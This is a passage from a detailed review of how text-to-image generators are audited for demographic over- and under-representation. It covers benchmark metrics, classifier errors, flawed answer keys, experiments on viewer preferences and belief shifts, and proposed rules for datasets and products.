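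Both failures have an F1 of 2/3. Using F1 therefore means counting a female pope and a missing female CEO as equally bad, which is a value judgement. Precision would matter more to someone making history slides, and recall to someone making a careers poster, so it is more useful to report the two separately.

Friedrich and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt with nine generators, including DALL-E 3, Imagen 3, Adobe Firefly and several versions of Stable Diffusion. Nearly all had high precision and low recall, meaning that they seldom added people who didn't belong but left out many who did. Firefly, the exception, over-diversified most, which fits the medical audit, where it drew women with prostate cancer. It also had the highest recall and the best F1 of the nine, so a generator can have the best F1 while making the most mistakes of the kind Google was criticized for.

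The team then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Steering only the attributes that a language model judged to be open was more precise than random steering, but rewriting the prompt using the same judgements had the highest precision, recall and F1. This is probably because generators follow stated attributes better than implied ones. Rewriting can state an attribute that a prompt only implies, such as the sex of a "pope", so that it is as explicit as it is in "firewoman".

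DIVBENCH can't detect overshoot, because its formulas count which labels appear, not how often. If 99 out of 100 CEOs are women and one is a man, both expected labels are present, so precision and recall are both 1. The formulas also set no minimum share for a label to count. If they were applied literally, one female pope in 100 images would lower precision as much as fifty. Since most generators scored high on precision, the team probably used some cut-off or counted image by image, but the paper doesn't give the rule.

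Measuring overshoot requires shares. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, used a simple pair of scores for each group:

over-representation = share in images − expected share, if positive

under-representation = expected share − share in images, if positive

If the expected share of men is 80% and the images show 55%, men are under-represented by 25 points and women over-represented by 25. Unlike total variation distance, these scores show the direction of the error. But they are only as accurate as the expected share, and it is much harder to find a group's historical share than to find out whether the group was present.

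### How far accuracy limits variety

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, worked out when a generator has to trade accuracy against variety. They collected 19 US statistics broken down by sex, race or both, such as unemployment, voter turnout and life expectancy, and wrote two kinds of question about each. A factual question is which group has the highest or lowest figure. An open question describes a situation in which the statistic shouldn't decide the answer, such as a security guard judging which of four strangers is least likely to have been involved in shoplifting.

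They scored factual questions by accuracy. For open questions, one measure was normalised entropy, the 0-to-1 evenness score that Bochernitsan's team also used.

Suppose a question has *k* possible groups and a model names the correct one with probability *a*. The wrong groups share the remaining 1 − *a*. To find the highest entropy the model can have, one maximises

−*a* log *a* − Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

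where *p*ⱼ is the probability of wrong group *j* and all the *p*ⱼ add up to 1 − *a*. Using a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition and setting the derivative to zero gives

−log *p*ⱼ − 1 + λ = 0

Since λ is the same for every group, all the *p*ⱼ must be equal, so each is (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1). Dividing by log *k*, the largest entropy possible with *k* groups, gives the bound:

maximum evenness = [−*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1))] / log *k*

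With two groups and 90% accuracy, using logarithms to base 2, the two terms are 0.137 and 0.332. They add up to 0.469, and log *k* is 1, so evenness can be at most 0.47. With four groups and 70% accuracy, each wrong group gets 10% if the errors are split equally. The terms are then 0.360 and 0.997, which add up to 1.357. Dividing by log 4, which is 2, gives at most 0.68. If all the errors fell in one group, evenness would be 0.44.

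Evenness can reach 1 for a model that guesses at random and is 0 for one that is always right. The bound also applies to averages over many questions, because the curve bends downwards, so the average of points on or below it is never above it.

However, the bound holds only if the same answers count towards both scores. It limits how varied a model's answers to factual questions can be, where variety is not wanted anyway, but it does not limit answers to other questions. GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the factual questions about sex correctly, and its evenness on them was 0.03, although the bound would have allowed about 0.26. On the basic open questions, its evenness was 0.97. A system that can tell the two kinds of question apart can do well on both, so the bound does not justify generating a female pope or an all-male set of CEOs.

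The published version, *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025), emphasizes this distinction more, arguing that earlier tests often confused factual correctness with fairness as a norm.

### Why the image results are hard to read

Huang's team also tested four image generators, Midjourney, DALL-E 3, SDXL-Turbo and FLUX-1.1-Pro, with 20 images per question. On the factual questions, the generators did little better than chance. Accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 58.4% for sex, where guessing would score 50%, and from 22.5% to 30.3% for race, where guessing would score 25%. DALL-E 3 was the most accurate on both.

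Huang and colleagues conclude that the generators lack knowledge of the world, but the prompts may be just as much at fault. Each prompt contains a definition of a statistic and a request for a portrait of a person "representing" its highest or lowest value. A portrait of one person can't show which group has the highest unemployment rate, and a woman can be unemployed even if the rate is higher among men. A generator could pass only by using an individual to represent a group average, a habit the open questions are meant to discourage. DoFaiR's factual prompts are better suited to images, since a picture can be right or wrong about who attended an event.

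The fairness score for open questions has its own peculiarity. It combines evenness, *E*, with a second measure, *K*, which is 1 if the generator draws the same mix of people for the highest and lowest value of a statistic, and falls towards 0 as the two mixes diverge:

fairness = *E* + *K* − *E* × *K*

A generator that draws only men under-diversifies as much as possible, yet it has *E* = 0 and *K* = 1, so its fairness is a perfect 1. Huang and colleagues intend this, because such a generator doesn't link men or women with crime or poverty. Midjourney had a fairness score of 0.99 for sex on the open questions, although its evenness, *E*, was 0.74, which corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21. *E* alone is therefore the score to use when looking for missing groups.

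One published result also looks wrong. The paper reports that FLUX's fairness score for race falls steeply, from 0.812 on the factual questions to 0.304 on the open ones. But applying the formula to the paper's own figures for the two parts of the score, 0.574 and 0.303, gives 0.70 for the open questions. The printed 0.304 is identical to FLUX's entry in another table, which measures distance from the bound. So the fall was probably about 11 points instead of 51, and FLUX's low overall ranking partly reflects this mistake.

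### When the classifier misreads a face

All these tests depend on software that classifies sex and race from a picture. Huang's team compared two such classifiers with labels from three people on 100 generated images. FairFace was wrong about sex 1.9% of the time and about race 19.6% of the time. DeepFace, another common choice, was wrong 20.6% and 38.3% of the time. The team labeled these figures "accuracy" but chose FairFace for its lower error rate, so they must be error rates. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 107 faces, in which FairFace would have made two mistakes on sex and 21 on race.

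A classifier error rate of 20% distorts DoFaiR's results more than those of some other tests, because DoFaiR marks a racial group as present if the classifier finds it anywhere in the picture. Suppose an image correctly shows five white men and the classifier misreads the race of each face with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. The chance that it reads all five correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so two-thirds of such images would seem to contain a group that isn't there. With ten men, 89% of images would. This could explain a good part of DALL-E 3's poor baseline, and it means that pictures with more people tend to score worse even if they are equally accurate.

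The fall after a diversity prompt is more reliable than the baseline because the team used the same classifier before and after. It would be misleading only if the diversity wording also made faces harder to classify or increased the number of faces per image.

Small error rates also matter when a test looks for any exception in a large set of images. If a classifier mislabels 2% of men as women, it has an 87% chance of mislabeling at least one of 100 male popes. Friedrich and colleagues used LLaVA as their classifier and acknowledge that it may be biased or mistaken, but they report no error rate for it.

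Error rates also vary with the pictures. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared FairFace and DeepFace on 5,000 historical scenes and found that the two classifiers agreed on sex in 95.9% of cases and on race in 90.8%. If the error rates found by Huang's team had applied, the classifiers could have agreed on sex in at most 81% of cases. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić discarded FairFace labels with confidence below 70%, which probably explains some of the difference. Agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy than a check by people, since two classifiers can make the same mistake.

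*ContextBias* (2026) checks the classifier without any hand labelling. It uses 220 prompts that state an attribute, such as "a photo of a *male* bartender", generates ten images from each, and counts how often the classifier finds the stated attribute in the resulting 2,200 images per generator. However, a generator sometimes ignores the prompt, and the check then counts the generator's error as the classifier's.

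The categories often don't fit the people being classified. Friedrich and colleagues sort everyone into African, East Asian, Indian or Western. Their fixed-race prompts include "sheikha" and "desert nomad", but there is no Middle Eastern label, so LLaVA can only classify an Arab woman as one of those four. DoFaiR's seven groups avoid that problem, but finer categories are easier to confuse. All the tests divide people into two sexes, so none can measure how often non-binary people appear.

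### Doubtful answer keys

A benchmark can mismeasure over-correction if its list of right answers is wrong. DIVBENCH includes "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race, although people of every race have won Olympic medals. It also includes "suffragette", although Sophia Duleep Singh, a prominent British suffragette, was the daughter of an Indian maharaja. A generator that drew either group accurately would lose points for over-diversification. These two prompts make up a tenth of the 20 in the category.

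Friedrich and colleagues define each group by a single attribute. They list "Wehrmacht soldier" under fixed sex but not fixed race, so their test would apparently not penalise the best-known error, an image of a Black soldier in a German Second World War uniform.

They checked their labels against Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. This works well for closed lists. For example, a query for every king of France returns a complete list, and all of them are men. It works less well for large groups such as Roman legionaries or Vikings, because most of them left no record and the database mostly lists famous people. If a demographic group is missing from those results, that doesn't show it was absent in history.

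Tests may also differ in which prompts they treat as fixed. *FairImagen*, which alters the encoded prompt, includes a small check on prompts where history supposedly determines the person's sex, such as one for a blacksmith. The check counts additional women as an error. DIVBENCH lists "craftsman" as open, so a correction that added women to pictures of manual trades could fail the first test and pass the second.

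When no records exist, some researchers use a language model's estimates instead. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić made 30,000 images of ordinary activities in ten periods, such as a person listening to music in the 17th century, and had GPT-4o estimate the plausible mix of people for each activity and period. They compared its estimates with historical statistics on education, farming and work, and found an average error of 4.6 percentage points. But those statistics go back only to the 19th century and give figures for continents, not races. The prompts also name no country, so it isn't clear which population the images should match. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić present the estimates as a rough reference point for spotting large deviations, and the estimates can't support much more than that.

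In their results, FLUX.1 drew more women in 17th- and 18th-century education scenes than GPT-4o's estimate of what was plausible. The prompts didn't ask for diversity, so the surplus probably comes from what the generator associates with education today. An image can therefore look over-corrected when nobody has tried to correct anything. To show that a diversity intervention caused the surplus, one has to compare images made with and without it, as the DoFaiR team did.

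Present-day statistics can be ambiguous too. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses 46% as the share of women among cleaners in the United States. This is a weighted average of two occupations: women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. A generator that drew 60% of cleaners as women would overshoot the average by 14 points and the figure for janitors by 31, but fall short of the figure for housekeepers by 29.

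### What newer tests add

The newest generators named in DoFaiR, DIVBENCH and Fact-or-Fair date from 2024. Most audits since then have used job titles and generally found too little variety, though not in every job or model.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* compared four versions of Stable Diffusion using 8,000 images across 20 jobs. The share of men was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in 3 Medium. Even in jobs that women mostly do, such as teaching and social work, 57.6% of the images showed men. Among the balanced jobs, the gap was widest for scientists, where women make up 48% of the US workforce but only 1% to 18% of the images. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which was correct on 48 of the 50 images they checked. A sample that small is compatible with an accuracy anywhere from about 87% to 99%, which is still high enough to rule out classifier error as the cause of such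 large gaps.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covers commercial generators including GPT Image 1 and Imagen 4. In stereotypically male jobs, men's share of the images was 12 percentage points higher than their share in US labour statistics. In stereotypically female jobs, it was 5.6 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In November 2026, Mucher and colleagues found that Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people by 20% on prompts that named a job.

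These audits can't show whether over-diversification has gone away. Their prompts are job titles, which rarely rule out any demographic group, so a generator that drew the Founding Fathers as a diverse group could pass all of them. The best recent figure for prompts with a fixed correct answer is still OpenAI's own. In March 2025, the company reported that GPT-4o's images matched the expected attributes 97% of the time on prompts it had chosen itself.

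Several 2026 tests address gaps in the older ones. One of them, *IMPLICIT-Bench*, has a vision model judge whether an image still matches the original prompt after a correction. This catches, for example, a correction that changes a lawyer's sex but produces an image that no longer shows a lawyer. The judge's instructions cover the subject, the action and the setting, but not whether the people are historically accurate, so an image of a female pope in the Vatican might well pass.

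Audits of group pictures need to measure the variety within each image, because only counting people across all the images would miss individual images with too little or too much variety. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested corrections on images of two to four people, with 4,500 images per method on each of two generators. One method, Embedding Arithmetic, gave the best racial balance across all images but made each image less varied than with no correction, because it pushed everyone in a picture towards the same group. The family pictures that DALL-E 3 drew after prompt rewriting had the opposite problem, too much variety within each picture.

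The measured result also depends on the generator's settings. The DoFaiR team ran Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 7.5, and Gupta and Brown used the same value for all four versions. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* argues that auditors should test a range of settings, even on generators that already have a correction, because the mix of people changes with guidance. A correction that meets its target at one setting may overshoot or fall short at another. The prompt's wording also changes the mix. Across five neutral phrasings of the same job, the standard deviation in the share of men rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 points in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A correction tuned on one phrasing could therefore miss its target by that much on another.

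## What viewers want and how images affect their beliefs

A developer who needs a target distribution could ask viewers what they want. Their answers would show which images they like, but not how those images affect their beliefs, because people can like an image that misleads them or dislike one that corrects a mistake. Researchers have mostly studied preferences and effects on beliefs in separate experiments.

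### Choosing among eleven pictures

The most detailed evidence on preferences comes from an experiment that Richter and colleagues published in August 2026. Its 719 participants were representative of the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. They first answered 15 questions, such as how many out of ten firefighters are men. Nine of the questions covered unrelated topics, such as depression, to hide the study's purpose.

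The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of six categories: CEO, firefighter, nurse, kindergarten teacher, thief or terrorist. The person saw eleven generated images of ten people each, with anything from no women to ten, and said which one was appropriate. (The study's word for the teachers was "kindergartner", which in the United States usually means a child. But participants guessed that 79% were female, so most of them probably understood it as intended.)

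26% chose exactly the share they had earlier estimated to be real, and only 5% chose equal numbers. Another 12% reversed the majority, for example by choosing mostly female firefighters, and 14% wanted only the majority sex, although they knew the other sex was present in the real group. Most of the remaining answers were close to the person's own estimate, often differing by just one person in ten. Richter and colleagues suspect that some of these people were aiming for the real share but had forgotten their estimate.

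The averages support the paper's main claim, that users prefer images to reflect reality. In all six categories, the average preference was on the same side of 50% as the average belief, and for firefighters, kindergarten teachers and thieves the two did not differ significantly. But the individual answers differ a lot by category. The table leaves out people who thought the real group was evenly split or who got the majority wrong, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

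| Category | Believed majority, on average | Wanted a smaller majority, or none | Wanted the believed share | Wanted a larger majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 80% men | 64% | 18% | 12% |
| Firefighter | 82% men | 28% | 32% | 37% |
| Nurse | 76% women | 50% | 26% | 18% |
| Kindergarten teacher | 79% women | 32% | 30% | 33% |
| Terrorist | 85% men | 39% | 24% | 32% |
| Thief | 73% men | 30% | 26% | 31% |

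The headline result is misleading for CEOs, because nearly two-thirds of participants wanted pictures with fewer men than they believed there were in reality: of all participants, 43% still wanted a male majority, 5% wanted equal numbers and 16% wanted mostly women. Forgetting can't explain this, because people who misremember their own answers should err in both directions, and only 12% wanted more men. The average participant believed that 20% of CEOs were women and preferred a picture with about 34%, almost halfway to an equal split. Male and female participants wanted the same change.

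That 34% is far above the Fortune 500 figure of 10% but very close to the 33% for all US chief executives. A generator that matched the 33% figure would therefore have suited the average participant, who believed the real share was much lower.

Support for over-representation is probably lower than the measured 16%. Between 12% and 13% of participants also wanted more women than men among thieves and terrorists. It is more likely that some people in every category answered carelessly or misunderstood the task than that these participants wanted to help women.

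People want images to lean the way they think the world leans, but often less strongly. In a regression that controlled for the type of category, people who believed the share of men was ten points higher preferred a share only about 4.5 points higher. The figure would have been ten if preferences matched beliefs exactly, though imprecise answers would lower it somewhat. No single setting would satisfy everyone, which is an argument for letting users choose the target.

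The study covered only sex and one country, so its results may not hold for race or for viewers elsewhere. It also measured people's beliefs about reality, which can be wrong. Richter and colleagues add that preferences "cannot determine what is ethically appropriate", and that people might answer differently after thinking about the principles involved.

### Asking about the rule instead

Equal shares get much more support when people are asked about a general rule. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) asked 525 people in the United States how image generators should show men and women at work. Of these, 44% chose the real shares, 32.4% chose equal shares, and 18.3% said it didn't matter. Only 4% chose to show more women than men in order to reduce inequality, and 1.3% chose to exaggerate the real gap.

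The answer options may explain much of the difference from Richter's 5%. They did not include images more balanced than reality but short of equal, which 43% of Richter's participants chose for CEOs, so people with that view had to pick either real or equal shares. The over-representation option mentioned only women, so it provides little evidence about whether people would like to see more male nurses.

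Answers also depended on what participants had just seen. Women who had seen only pictures of objects most often chose real shares, while those who had seen balanced or reversed pictures of workers most often chose equal shares. Men preferred real shares whatever they had seen. But the pictures made no significant difference when participants rated how acceptable each rule was, so the choices are weak evidence that exposure changes preferences.

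### Choosing a picture to use

People may also want something different when they need a single picture for a purpose. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, had people choose an image for a hypothetical business presentation from search results with altered shares of women. Participants were more likely to choose an image that showed the majority sex in that job, and they rated the results as better when more of the images showed that sex. For an evenly split job, they had no significant preference. This resembles the 14% in Richter's experiment who wanted to see only the majority sex. Someone looking for an illustration may want the most recognisable example, even if they would object to a generator that never drew anyone else.

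Those choices also depend on which images people are shown. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) report five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults in *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*. The more stereotyped images a set contained, the more likely people were to choose one. Making people aware of the stereotypes led them to correct their choices only when they considered the stereotype harmful. If a company sets its target by counting which images users keep, it is therefore partly measuring its own generator's output.

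### How far images shift estimates of familiar jobs

Kay and colleagues also tested whether images change what people believe. Participants estimated the share of women in various jobs and returned two weeks later. They then saw search results with an altered share of women and immediately gave a new estimate. Their answers fit this equation, with all shares in per cent:

later estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the images

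Suppose someone first guesses that 20% of the people in a job are women. Their predicted estimate is 24.8% after seeing images with 20% women and 26.9% after seeing images with 50% women. Raising the share of women in the images by 30 points therefore raises the predicted estimate by only 2.1 points.

The shift of about seven percentage points that other papers often cite from this result, as *Representativeness and face-ism* does, would require going from images with no women to images with only women. The effect was small partly because people already knew a good deal; their first estimates accounted for about 72% of the variation in the real shares. Kay and colleagues tested only a single exposure, but they expect seeing such images for years to have a larger effect. They base this on cultivation theory, which holds that repeated portrayals on television gradually shape beliefs about the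 world.

In a preregistered experiment reported in *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), 423 people each looked up 22 occupations on either Google Images or Google News, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. Everyone rated which sex they associated with each occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male. The image group's associations were 0.06 (3% of the scale's width) stronger than those of either other group. The news group's associations did not differ from the control group's. A photograph of a doctor usually shows the doctor's sex, which a news article can leave out.

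Some shifts were larger than the average. For example, people who searched for text rated "model" at −0.32, while people who searched for images rated it at −0.62. The main result also replicated that of an earlier study by the same team, which had nearly the same design.

Three days later, participants repeated an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a key. Someone who is faster when "men" shares a key with "science" is said to implicitly associate the two. Only the image group still had a significantly stronger association than the control group. However, the image and text groups had not differed significantly even on the first day, and the reliability of such tests is disputed. Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results suggestive. They do not report a three-day follow-up of the explicit ratings, so the experiment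 doesn't show how long those effects lasted.

Images can also change beliefs about workers' ages. In an experiment with 459 people, reported in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), one group searched Google for images of occupations before estimating the workers' ages. According to Science Media Centre Spain, the searches widened the perceived age gap between men and women by 5.46 years, although US census data show no systematic gap. Dylan Walsh, writing for the University of California, reports that participants also recommended hiring younger people for jobs they saw as female. A generator that drew equal numbers of male and female CEOs, but made all the women young, might therefore correct a belief about gender while distorting one about age.

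### After seeing generated managers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in December 2024, describes an experiment with Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. Men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers in the United States. On each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

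Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes is seven points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13), so the effect could be substantial or very small. A follow-up with a slightly different task replicated the effect, but nobody tested how long it lasts.

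The experiment is good evidence that skewed generated images can influence judgements, but it had no group that saw balanced or accurate pictures, so it can't show that correcting a generator would undo the effect. In a separate task, people who worked with an accurate program became better at judging the movement of dots on a screen. This gives some reason to expect accurate images to help too, though judging dots is very different from judging who holds a job.

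### Larger effects for unfamiliar jobs

Images have much more influence when viewers know little about the subject. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) used four jobs that few Americans could describe: chandler, draper, peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). The 130 participants saw some of these jobs in images with 90% men and others with equal numbers of men and women.

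Participants judged whether a person in the job was more likely to be a man or a woman. They answered "woman" 31% of the time after seeing the mostly male images and 58% after seeing the balanced ones. They then chose between a male and a female applicant. The published test statistics imply that they chose the woman about 39% of the time after the mostly male images and 64% after the balanced ones.

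The male-dominated images hardly changed participants' beliefs, because they already assumed that most of these workers were men. Nearly all the change came from the balanced images, which pushed answers past half. Participants may have noticed the women because they expected few. Each person also saw both kinds of image set, and the contrast may have enlarged the difference.

Two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, used image sets with 70% women instead of balanced ones. In both, participants expected employers to hire women, and in the second they were also more likely to choose a woman themselves. These are the strongest results in favour of aspirational images. But the jobs were obscure, the hiring was hypothetical, and participants answered shortly after a single exposure. The images would probably affect a student who has seen hundreds of engineers much less, since Kay found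 a small effect for familiar jobs.

### Reversed images and a failed replication

Sim and colleagues ran the most direct test of aspirational images from a generator, in three experiments with 1,881 people in total. Participants believed they were evaluating a new image generator. They saw four pictures for each of twelve occupations, six stereotypically male and six stereotypically female. All the pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, but the researchers controlled the ratio of men to women. In the reversed condition, every physicist was a woman and every nurse was a man.

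Afterwards, participants took an implicit association test that measured how strongly they linked brilliance with men. A score of 0 means no association, and a higher score means a stronger one. The baseline group saw only objects such as DVDs and books.

| Pictures | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All of the stereotypical sex | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
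| Half men, half women | 0.22 | not tested | 0.17 |
| Reversed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

In the first experiment, reversed pictures halved the score, which researchers would usually call a small to medium effect. In the second, the reversed group scored lower than people who had seen no pictures, at 0.18, but that difference was barely significant, and the difference from the objects group was not significant. In the third, the effect disappeared. Across the three experiments, the average reduction relative to the objects group was about 0.04, just too small to distinguish from zero.

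Sim and colleagues note that the third experiment took place in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration, when participants may have been tired of news about diversity and AI. They did not test this explanation, and it is just as possible that the first result was too high by chance. Results for particular groups were also inconsistent. In the first experiment, the effect depended on how often people used image generators but not on their age, while the second found the reverse.

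Pictures with equal shares of men and women had no effect in either experiment that tested them. Stereotypical pictures also had no effect, perhaps because participants already held the stereotypical association and saw only 48 pictures of workers. In the first two experiments, none of the pictures changed what participants said they believed about men, women and brilliance.

More frequent users of image generators did express more sexist views in both of those experiments. This correlation doesn't show whether the generators influenced their users or people with such views use them more.

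These experiments included only adults and measured their beliefs about other people. They did not measure the viewers' own ambitions, which matter most to Fazelpour and Magnani's argument. Testing that argument would require following girls or boys over time and asking which jobs they considered, ideally after years of seeing different images.

### Whether idealised images hide exclusion

The experiments give some support to Silk's worry that idealised pictures of boardrooms could hide a real imbalance. In Kay's equation, adding women to the images raises a viewer's estimate of women's share of a job, whatever the real share is. This makes the estimate more accurate if the viewer had underestimated the share, but less accurate if the viewer already had it right.

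Vlasceanu and Amodio's first experiment on images and hiring comes closest to testing this. Besides choosing an applicant, participants said who was most likely to be hired for the job. The results imply that they named a woman about 27% of the time after seeing mostly male images and 56% of the time after seeing balanced ones. They had learned nothing about employers, so they must have inferred hiring practices from the images. If real employers mostly hired men, the balanced images would have hidden that from participants.

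The arguments for and against aspirational images therefore rely partly on the same effect. An image that raises viewers' estimates of how many engineers are women might help them picture women as engineers, but also make them less likely to notice that engineering firms exclude women.

But the argument about concealment also assumes that people who overestimate women's share become less worried about discrimination or less willing to support measures against it. None of these experiments tested that assumption. Researchers could do so by showing people accurate or idealised images of a real profession, then measuring both their estimates and their support for action on hiring. They could also test whether a caption giving the true share prevents the mistake. If it does, a careers poster could show equal numbers without misinforming anyone.

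### Whether they provoke a backlash

Viewers may also resent images that seem designed to improve them. Richter and colleagues argue that ignoring users' expectations, or trying to educate users, could anger people and widen social divisions, and they cite Gemini's picture of German soldiers as an example. Much of the anger over that picture was about its historical inaccuracy, so that reaction is a poor guide to how people would respond to a picture of an invented CEO. Richter's experiment measured which images people found appropriate, but not how they would react to getting different ones.

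One result from Sim and colleagues hints at a backlash against balanced images, but on its own it is too weak to establish one. In the first experiment, among people who had seen equal numbers of men and women, men scored higher than women on benevolent sexism (an average of 0.96 versus 0.44), which includes the idea that women need men's protection. The measure was exploratory, and the difference only just reached significance among many tests. The pattern did not appear with the reversed pictures, which depart further from the stereotype, or for hostile sexism.

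Some men may not respond to the images. In the second experiment, women who saw reversed pictures implicitly associated men with brilliance less strongly than women who saw objects did, while men's scores were about the same in both groups. However, the difference between the sexes was not quite statistically significant, and Vlasceanu and Amodio found no sex difference in how balanced images changed people's idea of a typical worker.

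Sim's participants also didn't know that the researchers had chosen the mix of men and women. A backlash seems more likely when people believe that a company is deliberately trying to change their minds, as many of Gemini's critics did. The openness that Richter and colleagues ask of developers would be more honest, but it would also tell viewers that the mix was deliberate. None of these experiments tested whether being told this would reassure or annoy them.

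## Rules for data, products and public purchasing

Viewers disagree about which people they want generated images to show, and no experiment can settle what a developer should aim for. Most proposed rules therefore leave the choice of target distribution open and require whoever makes it to record it, show it to users or test the result. Governments have also added rules for the AI products they buy and for marking generated images.

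### Records for rebalanced data

If half of the engineers in a dataset are women, users can't tell from the images whether the makers balanced the set on purpose or photographed people somewhere with many female engineers. Zheng and colleagues want developers to state what an adjustment is for, how large it is and which groups will appear less often. Smith and colleagues ask researchers to explain why they chose a target, what value judgements it involves, and how they handle uncertainty and errors. Dataset makers could include this information with the images, along with the reference population.

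For Runway's synthetic images, it might record that the makers wanted equal numbers of men and women, that the images were meant for open prompts and not dated scenes, and that the skin-tone labels were often wrong. This would not have stopped Stable Diffusion 1.5 from producing 61% women after fine-tuning, but readers would have seen at once that the model had overshot, which the ratio of women to men obscured. Anyone who later collected the balanced images would also know not to use them as evidence of how many men and women do each job.

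Whitney and Norman cite work by Hutchinson and colleagues that calls for a different kind of document at each stage of a dataset's development. These documents are more useful than one note at the end, because a filter or a labeller can change the mix of people in the dataset after someone has chosen the target.

Developers also need to know which images are synthetic, but labels alone don't keep those images separate from photographs. Adobe promotes its Firefly generator as trained on licensed and public-domain pictures, but Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of the training images came from AI generators, including Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe's stock library, where Adobe requires AI-generated pictures to be labeled. Adobe could have excluded the images but chose to train on them.

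An "AI-generated" label alone also doesn't show whether the women among the engineers come from a deliberate correction or from the generator's default. A collector needs that information most for judging representation, and needs the record of the target as well as the label to get it.

### Consent and a say for the people depicted

A dataset made to include more people can still wrong the people in it. IBM built one called Diversity in Faces from publicly available photographs to help make facial recognition fairer. People in the photographs sued in *Vance v. IBM* under an Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data. Whitney and Norman use the case to show that a photograph can be public without being free for every use. Someone who posts one online may not have agreed to its use in training facial recognition.

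They also distinguish the copyright holder, who is often the photographer, from the data subject, who is the person in the picture, and the model subject, who is anyone the finished system affects. A licence from the photographer therefore doesn't show that the person photographed agreed.

The strictest proposal Whitney and Norman discuss, from Brown and colleagues, is to train only on data that people have explicitly released to the public. This would rule out much of what LAION collected. It could also make groups that are already scarce in the training data scarcer, if few of their members have released pictures this way. Whitney and Norman see a legitimate role here for synthetic data made from pictures whose subjects consented.

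Consent lets people refuse, but it gives them little influence over how they appear. To give them more, Whitney and Norman turn to a scale by Patel and colleagues with five levels of participation in decisions about data. At the lowest level, a company tells people how it uses their data. At the next three, it consults them through surveys, involves them in panels, or designs the rules with them. At the highest, a citizen-led board makes the decisions.

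The level matters in a case like DALL-E's pictures of Iranian schoolgirls in 2040, in which today's social rules still applied. With a survey, the developer would have learned that Iranians disagree about compulsory hijab, and would then have chosen what to show. A board would have had to make that choice itself or insist on showing more than one future.

Groves and colleagues, whom Whitney and Norman quote, found that the profit motive and worries about exploitation keep participatory methods out of commercial AI laboratories. Asking people to help without paying them or giving them any power can amount to free labour. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing".

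### What a product could show its users

The most basic product rule, which Google stated after the Gemini failure, is that open prompts should produce variety and specific prompts should produce what they specify. Wang and colleagues' idea of difference awareness supports this rule. To follow it, a generator would have to check each attribute of the people it depicts against both the prompt and the facts about the scene, which would have prevented Gemini's images of female popes. It would also need a fallback for scenes whose facts it can't find, and asking the user is safer than assuming that any mix of people is acceptable.

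Showing users the rewritten prompt is easier, because the text already exists. If DALL-E 3's users had seen that "a family" had become five people of five different descents, they could have deleted the descents and tried again. Chat products usually still hide this text. A rule requiring them to show it may also miss changes made by other means. If Google changed Gemini's behaviour by further training instead of rewriting, the prompt may have contained nothing unusual.

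*Who Defines Fairness?* proposes letting users set the target, which suits open prompts such as "a CEO". A user could see that the default was equal shares and replace them with real-world shares. OpenAI's stated long-term goal is to match the people in the picture to the user's location, which makes the choice for the user. Neither approach helps a user who asks for a historical scene without knowing who was there.

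The remaining proposal is to publish test results, which can reveal a fault in any part of the system. A test with a few dozen historical prompts would very probably have exposed Gemini's errors before users did. OpenAI published such results for GPT-4o, but OpenAI's and Google's 2026 model documents contain none. The companies have done more to mark the origin of pictures. Google embeds an invisible watermark called SynthID, while OpenAI and Adobe attach signed metadata.

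Smith and colleagues want each test of a correction to measure five things: bias reduction relative to a defined target, image quality, how well the picture follows the prompt, performance on unfamiliar concepts, and side effects. Many researchers who publish corrections report only some of these, so a method can look successful because nobody measured what it damaged.

### An ideal and a pass mark

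Judging whether a product is good enough takes a pass mark as well as a published score. Smith and colleagues use the term target fairness for work that states an ideal, such as equal shares, and measures the distance from it. Threshold fairness also sets the largest acceptable distance. If women make up 42% of a generator's lawyers and the target is 50%, the gap under target fairness is eight percentage points. Under threshold fairness, the generator passes if the tolerance is ten points and fails if it is five.

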